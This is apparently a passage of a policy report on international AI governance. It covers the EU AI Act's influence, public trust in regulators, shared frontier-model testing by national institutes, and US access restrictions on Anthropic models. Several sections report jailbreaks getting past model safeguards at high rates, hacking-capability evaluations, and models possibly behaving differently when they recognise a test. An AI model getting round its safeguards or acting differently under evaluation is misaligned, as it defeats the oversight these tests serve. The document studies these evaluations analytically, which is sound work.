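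Among companies that named a framework, 12 per cent cited NIST's voluntary risk management framework and 10 per cent cited the voluntary AI standards from ISO and the IEC. Companies cited the EU Act more than four times as often as either. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO take this as evidence that companies respond to legal obligation. Trust in the EU could have contributed too, but NIST and ISO also have strong technical reputations, and they cannot fine companies, whereas the Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover.

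### Whom the public trusts to regulate AI

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports on a 2025 survey of adults in 25 countries. Its percentages are medians across those countries.

| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The EU's lead comes partly from trust outside its member states. A median of 54 per cent trusted the EU on AI in the nine member states surveyed, compared with 48 per cent in the other 16 countries. Opinion varied widely within both groups. Around seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU, compared with about four in ten Greeks and Italians. Majorities in Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia, Australia and Canada trusted it, but about a third or fewer did in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. Americans were almost evenly divided,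 with 43 per cent trusting the EU and 40 per cent not.

Trust in regulators differed widely by political views. In the Netherlands, 85 per cent of people on the left trusted the EU to regulate AI, against 61 per cent on the right. In Germany, 43 per cent of people who supported the right-wing populist AfD trusted the EU to do so, against 78 per cent of everyone else. Trust in the United States was higher on the right. In Australia, 53 per cent of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, against 15 per cent on the left.

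Age made the most difference to trust in China. In 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely to trust China than those aged 50 and over. In Spain, 54 per cent of the younger group trusted China, compared with 21 per cent of the older group. Young adults were also more likely to trust the United States in 10 countries. Pew does not report a similar age gap for the EU.

Many respondents may have been expressing their general opinion of each regulator, since few people can have compared the EU's AI rules with American or Chinese ones. In Poland, 61 per cent of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. The question also covered only effective regulation, which is closest to the belief about competence in Mayer and colleagues' model. Someone could think the EU regulates well and still doubt that it would consider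 the interests of people in Kenya.

### Whether trusting countries followed the Act

Pew Research Center did not ask whether trust affects legislation, but its results allow a rough comparison with what governments have done:

| Country | Public trust in the EU on AI | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Majority | Drafted a similar bill, which lapsed |
| Australia | Majority | Relied on existing consumer and data laws |
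| Kenya and Nigeria | Majority | Published AI strategies that draw on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
| Brazil | About a third or less | The Senate approved a bill with similar risk categories |

Of the five countries, Brazil had the least public trust in the EU but came closest to passing an EU-style law. It already had a data protection law inspired by the GDPR, so its legislators were used to working from European models. Its Senate also voted before Pew conducted its survey. Five countries are too few to show that trust has no effect, but they provide no evidence that public trust in the EU leads governments to copy the Act.

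In a proper test, researchers would have coders score each country's law against the Act, one provision at a time, without knowing which country wrote it. They would then compare the scores with levels of trust before the law passed, among officials and legislators as well as the public. They would have to control for exports to the EU, membership of the European Economic Area, the size of the country's AI industry and whether it already had a law like the GDPR.

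Pew's 16 non-EU countries would be too few to test whether trust and similarity are correlated. The correlation would have to reach about 0.5 before chance became an unlikely explanation, even without accounting for the other influences.

The postponement of July 2026 may offer a better test. By missing its own deadline, the EU gave other governments a reason to doubt its competence and reliability, while its market stayed the same size. If legislators drafting similar bills dropped them and cited the delay, market size could not explain their decision. Researchers would still need to determine whether those legislators had lost trust in the EU or simply saw no point in imposing costs on their companies before Europe did.

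### One experiment among several

Crum doubts that the Act will set a worldwide standard. His alternative is "experimentalist governance", Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of how governments act when they face the same problem and don't know the best solution. Each tries its own rules, watches the others' results and copies selectively. The EU would then learn from other countries as well as teach them.

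Crum thinks other countries are unlikely to copy the EU AI Act whole, partly because people know so little about AI's risks and partly because the Act is unfinished. It clearly bans some practices, but otherwise it mostly sets out procedures and leaves the details for later. It also tries two approaches at once, with national authorities supervising high-risk systems and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models.

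Events since Crum wrote in 2025 have mostly supported this view, especially the EU's decision to revise the Act before its main rules applied. South Korea's law also fits, because it includes some of the EU's ideas but leaves out the most expensive ones. But the theory is hard to disprove, since it is consistent with almost any mixture of copying and difference. Its most testable prediction is that governments will wait for results. Crum's explanation will look much stronger if they wait until after 2027 and adopt only the parts that succeeded. If many of them instead copy the high-risk rules before anyone has seen them work, they will be following the EU's reputation or its market.

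Almada and Radu worry that other countries might trust the EU's model too much. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and they have given it no general power over fundamental rights. It therefore based the Act on its power to regulate the single market and wrote it largely as a product safety law. Under such laws, risk is calculated by multiplying a harm's likelihood by its severity. That works for a machine that might injure its operator, but less well for rights violations that are hard to measure or that build up gradually. A hiring tool with a slight bias might do little harm to any one applicant and still keep a whole group out of good jobs.

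Most other countries have no such limit on their powers, so if they copied the Act, they would adopt a solution to a legal problem they don't have, along with its weaknesses. Almada and Radu expect the EU's reputation for strictness to make this worse, because companies and users may assume that anything meeting EU standards must protect people's rights. High trust in a sponsor could then help a poor standard spread.

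So far, few governments have copied enough of the Act for this to happen through legislation. It could still happen through products, depending on what CEN and CENELEC put in the standards they are writing. The EU may also influence other countries indirectly. It pressed for the Council of Europe's AI treaty to be compatible with the Act, so Switzerland may have adopted part of the European approach by choosing the treaty instead.

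## Shared testing methods for frontier AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them for serious risks but gives little detail about how. Government institutes in several countries have been working out methods together. They share software and advice readily, but for important results they have tended to run their own tests as well.

Small choices in testing method can greatly change a result. In October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on how well GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could write code that exploits security flaws. The model first scored 0.61 out of 16, lower than its predecessor. After the institute changed three settings in its test software, the model scored 8.34, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

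### What an evaluation consists of

A frontier AI evaluation tests whether one of the most capable models can do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards fail. The tester needs access to the model, test items, a scoring method and a way to draw out the model's full ability.

The items can be multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions or tasks that the model works through with software tools. The Japanese institute used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, has also used it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that for each task the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

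Drawing out a model's ability matters because a badly run test can make a capable model look harmless. GLM-5.3 had to submit its attack code to a scoring tool, but in 32 of the 41 tasks it never did. After noticing this in its records, the institute set the software to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it and explicitly switched on the model's reasoning mode. Calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181, though the institute could not tell which change made the most difference.

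Scoring is simple on ExploitBench, because the tool runs the code and records what it achieved. An open-ended answer about biology usually needs an expert or another AI model to mark it. Testers also have to decide how many attempts to count. If a model has a chance *q* of solving a task each time it tries, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

If a model succeeds on 20 per cent of single attempts (*q* = 0.2), it succeeds 49 per cent of the time when the tester counts the best of three attempts. Two honest testers can therefore report very different scores for the same model.

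Access to a model depends on its developer. The Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and let others use the models only through their own services or approved cloud providers.

| Part of the evaluation | What an outside country can check |
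|---|---|
| Test items | Everything if they are public, very little if they are secret |
| Drawing out ability | The settings, if the tester publishes them with full records |
| Scoring | Easy where a program runs the answer, harder where an AI model marks it |
| Access | Anyone can repeat a test of an open-weight model. For a closed model, the developer decides |

### Secret test items and privileged access

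Testers have good reasons to keep test questions secret. Models learn from text on the internet, so a high score on a public test may show only that the model was trained on the answers. Detailed questions about weapons or hacking could also help an attacker. But if the questions are secret, a foreign government has to trust whoever chose them, much as users of P-256 had to trust the NSA's seeds.

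A CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much can depend on secret items. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful comparison because DeepSeek's figures put the two models roughly level:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
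| Average of six public tests in science, mathematics and software | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges, public) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software, secret) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning puzzles, non-public set) | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek may have trained its model on the public tests, or those tests may now be too easy to separate good models. A sceptic could also suspect that CAISI chose secret tests that suit American models. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, but outsiders can't confirm this. The hacking challenges offer a partial check because anyone can run them. The gap there is nearly as wide, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32 per cent from only some of the tasks.

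CAISI combines each model's test results into one score with a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the model's chance of success. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

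Only two of the nine tests CAISI listed for DeepSeek's model were non-public, but they carried 30 per cent of the weight. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and the reasoning puzzles were the only test it listed for one of them.

Tests that rely on privileged access are also hard for other countries to repeat. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it tested versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. A third country can download the Chinese model and repeat that half of the comparison, but it needs the American companies' permission to repeat the other half. An estimate of how far China lags behind depends on both halves. Access can also disappear, as it did in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks.

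A government that works with the tester has to take less on trust. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models jointly with CAISI and its predecessor since 2024, so it can see methods that others have to accept without seeing. CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets (NIST lists the agreement among the centre's announcements).

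### A network of ten testers

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom is coordinating the network in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

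China is not a member of the Network. Distrust is a plausible reason, but the membership list is weak evidence for it because India is not a member either, even though it has set up its own institute and hosted the summit where the Network planned to meet in February 2026.

Members have run three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | Design | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, accuracy when summarising supplied text, and use of several languages | Small differences in method and settings could change the results |
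| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu | The strength of safeguards varied between languages, and AI judges needed human checks |
| July 2025 | AI agents, which plan and use tools, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Testers need to examine the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer |

The American institute helped lead the first exercise with Britain and Singapore. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists nine participants in the second: Australia, Singapore, Japan, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. These are all the members except the United States. The department's account of the third exercise, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), lists the same nine.

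Neither account explains why the United States was absent. The reason may be that the new administration was reorganising its institute in the first half of 2025. The United States has not objected to joint tests in general, since it ran one with Britain in July 2026. The other nine members continued without the United States, so its participation was not essential for developing shared methods.

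These exercises required little trust. The participants wanted to improve their methods, not rank models, and nobody had to approve a product on the basis of tests by another country's institute.

### What the members agreed in 2026

The Network published its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a guide for outside evaluators who test models for companies and governments. Its main recommendations are practical:

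- Decide what a test is for, and exactly what it measures, before running it.
- Mark every model's answers by the same criteria. The instructions to each model may differ if the aim is to find its best performance.
- Adjust the settings on one set of items and report results from another. As a starting point, testers might keep 20 to 30 per cent of the items for the final result.
- Keep full records, including the model's version, the settings and every answer.
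- Read some of the records to look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online.

The Japanese test of GLM-5.3 shows why the advice about separate items is hard to follow. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, and 20 to 30 per cent of them would be only 8 to 12. The institute instead changed its settings after seeing the results on all the tasks, then ran the same tasks again. This probably did not distort the result much, because the institute was repairing an obvious fault rather than trying one setting after another to raise the score. Its records also let it explain the change.

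Members did not agree on whether a cheaper version of a test is good practice, or on what an evaluator with little money should do first. They also don't know how to tell when a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes essays in which individual institutes gave their views. Canada's institute argued for being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous data and successful ways around safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators to start with the decision that a test will inform.

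The guide's exclusions matter more than the open questions. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people with dangerous work, or tests of agents, although many of its recommendations also apply to agents. Most of the tests that governments have used to judge Chinese models' hacking ability fall into these categories. The guide also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

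Members have therefore agreed first on the least sensitive part of the work. They also started there because they expected new evaluators to begin with automated tests. They plan to work on agents next.

### The American position inside the Network

The US centre has changed its name and purpose since it helped found the Network. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards".

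In February 2026 the Network's members published eight points of consensus on testing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) stated that CAISI took part in the Network to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests". AISI's announcement of the same agreement emphasised trust in AI and wider adoption, and contained no similar statement about British interests.

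Partners' later conduct suggests that the statement did not deter them. The July guide cites AI 800-2, a NIST draft on automated tests, throughout and describes itself as complementing the draft. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, then promoted the guide in Australia. AISI tested a Chinese model with CAISI the same month.

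Partners could sign without trusting American intentions, because they could read every recommendation, none is binding, and nothing in the text gives the United States access to their systems. Copying the GDPR is similarly safe for a wary government. Institutes that want to test the most capable American models before release also have reason to stay on good terms with Washington. If partners let an American test result replace their own, that would be better evidence of trust.

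### Who uses the shared tools

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in 2024. The program sends tasks to a model, gives it tools, scores the answers and keeps the records. CAISI used an agent built into Inspect for its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect to test GLM-5.2. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, also moved its tests to Inspect. The Network's guide recommends such software and gives Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples.

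CAISI, an American centre ordered to seek dominance in standards, relies on Inspect, a British tool. Quality and network effects can explain this choice. A test written for Inspect will run for everyone else who uses it, and CAISI took at least one of its science tests ready-made from Inspect's library. Market pull cannot explain the choice, because using Inspect does not help anyone sell in Britain. The choice also requires little trust in Britain, since CAISI can read the code and run it on its own computers.

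Formal standards have incorporated less of this work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evidence that evaluations measure what they should, that their results hold outside the test, and that others can reproduce them. The code appeared a year before the Network's guide, which cites it, so the EU influenced the Network here. ISO and the IEC have published a general guide to testing AI systems but no agreed test for dangerous abilities, and the EU's new quality management standard does not provide one either. NIST is still writing further guidance and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

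### How CAISI judged Chinese models

CAISI published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best DeepSeek model solved over 20 per cent fewer software and hacking tasks than the best American one. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

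The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A French or Indian minister could say the same about relying on American AI. The evaluation also measured how often models repeated misleading claims that favoured the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many from DeepSeek as from American models. Another government might reasonably want models tested for American political bias too.

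The political presentation gave foreigners a reason to doubt CAISI's impartiality, but some of CAISI's later findings favored Chinese models. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but by May 2026 it had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. In July it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that the model resisted hijacking attempts better than other Chinese models. It also found that GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions about biology than American models did.

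Even favourable findings cannot prove that CAISI is neutral. Finding a Chinese model weak supports the claim of American dominance, while finding one dangerously capable supports restrictions on Chinese AI. Someone who suspects CAISI can find a motive for either result, so having other testers repeat the work does more to address that suspicion.

Several have. UK AISI ran its own tests of GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026, and found its hacking ability similar to that of American models from between November 2025 and February 2026. CAISI had also compared its hacking ability with that of the February model, Opus 4.6. Results from ExploitBench allow a closer comparison. The percentages below are shares of the maximum score:

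| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese institute, first run | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japanese institute, after changing the settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% |
| AISI and CAISI together | 24% | Not tested |
| Z.ai | Not reported | About 54% |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 should be higher than the Japanese institute's because CAISI counted the best of the model's three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute gave it one attempt. Otherwise the later figures agree fairly well. Z.ai did not disagree with CAISI about how capable the model was. Z.ai's own score was slightly lower than CAISI's and slightly higher than Japan's.

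The joint British and American test covered another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which the best American models did in about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

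Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models succeeded in six or seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and noted that the simulated network had no defenders.

### Whether one institute's result can replace another's

Japan published its test of GLM-5.3 six weeks after CAISI published its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so the Japanese institute already had an American assessment. Earlier in October, the institute had reported that advanced attack abilities had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It tested GLM-5.3 using the same method to find out whether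 this was still true, not because it thought CAISI was wrong.

Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks took about 74 hours of computing and would have cost an estimated $679 in usage fees. At that price, under the earlier rule for repeating foreign tests, even a government that trusts CAISI almost completely could have reason to repeat its test. Suppose the institute thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that CAISI had missed something serious, and a 50 per cent chance that repeating the test would reveal the mistake. Leaving out staff time, it should still repeat the test if a mistake would cost Japan more than about $136,000.

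A repeated test is not always more accurate than the original. If the Japanese institute had published its first score, GLM-5.3 would have wrongly appeared nearly harmless. The Network's guide advises testers to compare early results with published ones and investigate large differences. CAISI does this too. Before testing GLM-5.2, it reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores to make sure it had set the model up correctly. Governments therefore check their own work against each other's results, and even the developer's, without treating those results as final.

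None of the Network's published agreements requires members to accept one another's test results. As with aircraft, a country that cannot repeat a test still has to choose whose results to believe. Most countries with good institutes cannot repeat tests on a closed American model.

AISI may be well placed to earn that kind of trust. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a comment from a British think tank, argues that Britain can contribute "technical institutional credibility" while Washington and Beijing compete. It also advises Britain not to follow the United States if it restricts Chinese models, partly because British start-ups depend on cheap open-weight AI. On this view, Britain can use the same test results as Washington and reach a different decision. However, this assessment of AISI's reputation comes from its own country, so it is weak evidence of how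 other countries see it.

### China's own tests

China has no single government laboratory that closely resembles CAISI or AISI. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, also tests models.

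The compulsory tests mainly concern what a chatbot says to the public. In 2024 the national standards committee TC260 told providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on subjects from discrimination to political content. When testers draw 1,000 of them at random, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

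Other countries could easily copy this method, since the pass marks are public and simple. The questions are a greater obstacle because they cover challenges to China's political system.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, is closer to Western concerns because it covers the misuse of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control. But it sets out principles and measures more than exact tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a more detailed framework in July 2025. It defines "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models against it and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line. As an outsider, it could test only the versions of the American models that the companies offered to customers.

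Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 gives some idea of how Chinese companies treat these risks. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons.

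The safeguards were weak despite the delay. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, bypassed them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that it is careless, but the weights are public, so Z.ai, the Japanese institute or anyone else with the hardware can repeat the experiment. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's own models as thoroughly.

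## American, Chinese and European bids to set frontier AI rules

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. Allied governments complained that they could no longer rely on American technology, but they mainly responded by asking for their access back. In the months that followed, the United States, China and France each collected signatures for their own approach to frontier AI. Signing required little, and signatories acted more out of dependence and diplomacy than confidence in the sponsor.

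### Who lost access in June 2026

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person". The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly build a way to check its customers' nationality, so Americans lost access to the models too. Its other models stayed available.

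The government acted after Amazon reportedly told officials about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the official letter gave no details. It believed the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix any flaws, and said rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders at other companies also asked the government to drop the restrictions.

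Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the government reversed itself in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues the order and Anthropic announces that it is removing both models |
| 26 June | Anthropic says the government will let a selected group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
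| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available worldwide again. Anthropic is still working with the government on foreign access to Mythos 5 |

British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Many Europeans lost only the chance to use Mythos, which is especially good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic had offered it to the EU in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order came days later, before any European bank had received it.

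### What allied governments said and did

The G7 leaders met in France a few days after the order. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, insisted that the United States had no more trustworthy partner than Europe (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). He also called the episode further proof that the EU needed more technology of its own. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the need to "build out and diversify", and compared the danger of relying on a single AI provider to the 2008 financial crisis. Semafor's *US Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that European leaders were united in calling for Europe to develop its own frontier models.

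Most of the policies that seemed to respond to these calls predated the order. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, notes that the European Commission had unveiled its plans to boost European AI earlier in June. Canada had already announced its plan to help like-minded countries build an alternative to the largest developers, and Britain already had a £500 million fund for home-grown AI. The order cannot have caused these announcements, although it gave the governments a better argument for spending the money.

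Their most direct response was to seek an exemption. Delegates at the G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). The partners could have been countries or companies. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that the Europeans were expected to avoid the quarrel between President Trump and Anthropic and lobby for trusted-partner status.

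Other cooperation continued. When the order arrived, the Commission was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. On 25 June, with the order still in force, American officials announced new initiatives to expand the alliance, as The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported. In July, Britain's AISI and CAISI jointly tested a Chinese model, and the international testing network published a guide that drew on an American draft. None of these reactions involved giving up an American test or safety rule.

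One reason is that the order damaged only one of the three beliefs that make up trust. It gave allies grounds to doubt that the United States would keep supplying them, but no new evidence about whether American engineers could test a model properly. In the adoption rule, doubts about reliability reduce *M*, which here includes access to the sponsor's models as well as its market. With the earlier invented numbers and *d* at 0.5, a government that trusts the sponsor (*p* = 0.05) has a balance of +5. If it stops counting on access altogether, *M* falls from 3 to 0 and the balance is still +2. A mildly suspicious government (*p* = 0.2) starts at +2 and falls to −1, so it would refuse. The loss of reliability should therefore matter most for countries that already had other doubts.

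The order may also have given allies a stronger motive to follow American rules. If Washington can decide overnight who uses the best models, a government has more to gain from being on Washington's list of trusted partners. Someone who saw only that the government later complied could easily mistake this motive for trust.

### Britain's testers and the American request

Britain had reason to expect better treatment than the rest of Europe. *Europe 2031*, a scenario published in June, describes a future in which the United States grants access to AI in tiers, with Britain in the top tier because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence group (New Statesman, 2026). But when the British government asked for an exemption from the June order, a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance". Britain got Fable 5 back at the same time as everyone else.

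In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had let AISI test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June. It did not do the same with Mythos 5.1, which it released to approved partners on 1 September, although similar American organisations got access (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

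This is awkward for Britain's own plan to shape the rules through principles and technical best practice. British methods are voluntary and spread through AISI's Inspect software and the testing network's guide.

Using Inspect requires little trust, but Britain has no frontier model to withhold and a fairly small market, so trust in AISI's competence is still the best explanation for its wider influence. The American request limits the value of that trust, because if AISI receives a new American model late, governments that rely on its results will get them late too.

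### The American accord and the unpublished framework

The American, Chinese and French initiatives attracted very different signatories:

| Initiative | Date | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 16 July 2026 | China and 28 other founders, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia. Seven more signed by the end of July | Governments only |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
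| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

The US government wants American practice to spread without an international body in charge of it. Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House instead offered allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The June order made that offer of sovereignty less convincing, because a country that uses a model on Anthropic's servers keeps its access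 only as long as Washington permits it.

The White House accord asks companies to set up four layers of control over their most capable models. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them, these are:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
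- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them.

The accord is two pages long and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that a new Super Intelligence Force will put the accord into practice, and that the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards.

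Trust in the sponsor does not easily explain why Anthropic signed. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the two were in court over it. Trump had called the company "radical left". Rivals on much better terms with him also signed. Dependence on the government is a likelier motive, because all six companies are American and the government had just shown that it could stop sales of a model worldwide. Anthropic may also have agreed with the text, since it says it already favours outside testing and wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair process.

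The best argument that trust played a role is that companies expected this government to leave the details to them. But trust in its intentions towards AI companies would not reassure a foreign government.

No other country has signed the accord, though a government could copy its four layers into law without permission. The US government's procedure for reviewing new models is much harder to copy because it is confidential. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily before release. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials had not published the framework behind it. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners asked Trump to publish it. Foreign experts cannot evaluate the procedure without reading it, just as they could not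 evaluate the secret cipher in China's WAPI standard.

The United States currently has no stable process for reviewing frontier models that its allies could recognise. Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency, protected from political and industry pressure, to review the models' security, and that the United States work towards mutual recognition with its allies. The agency would give allies a predictable process to examine before they relied on its decisions.

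### What the developers want

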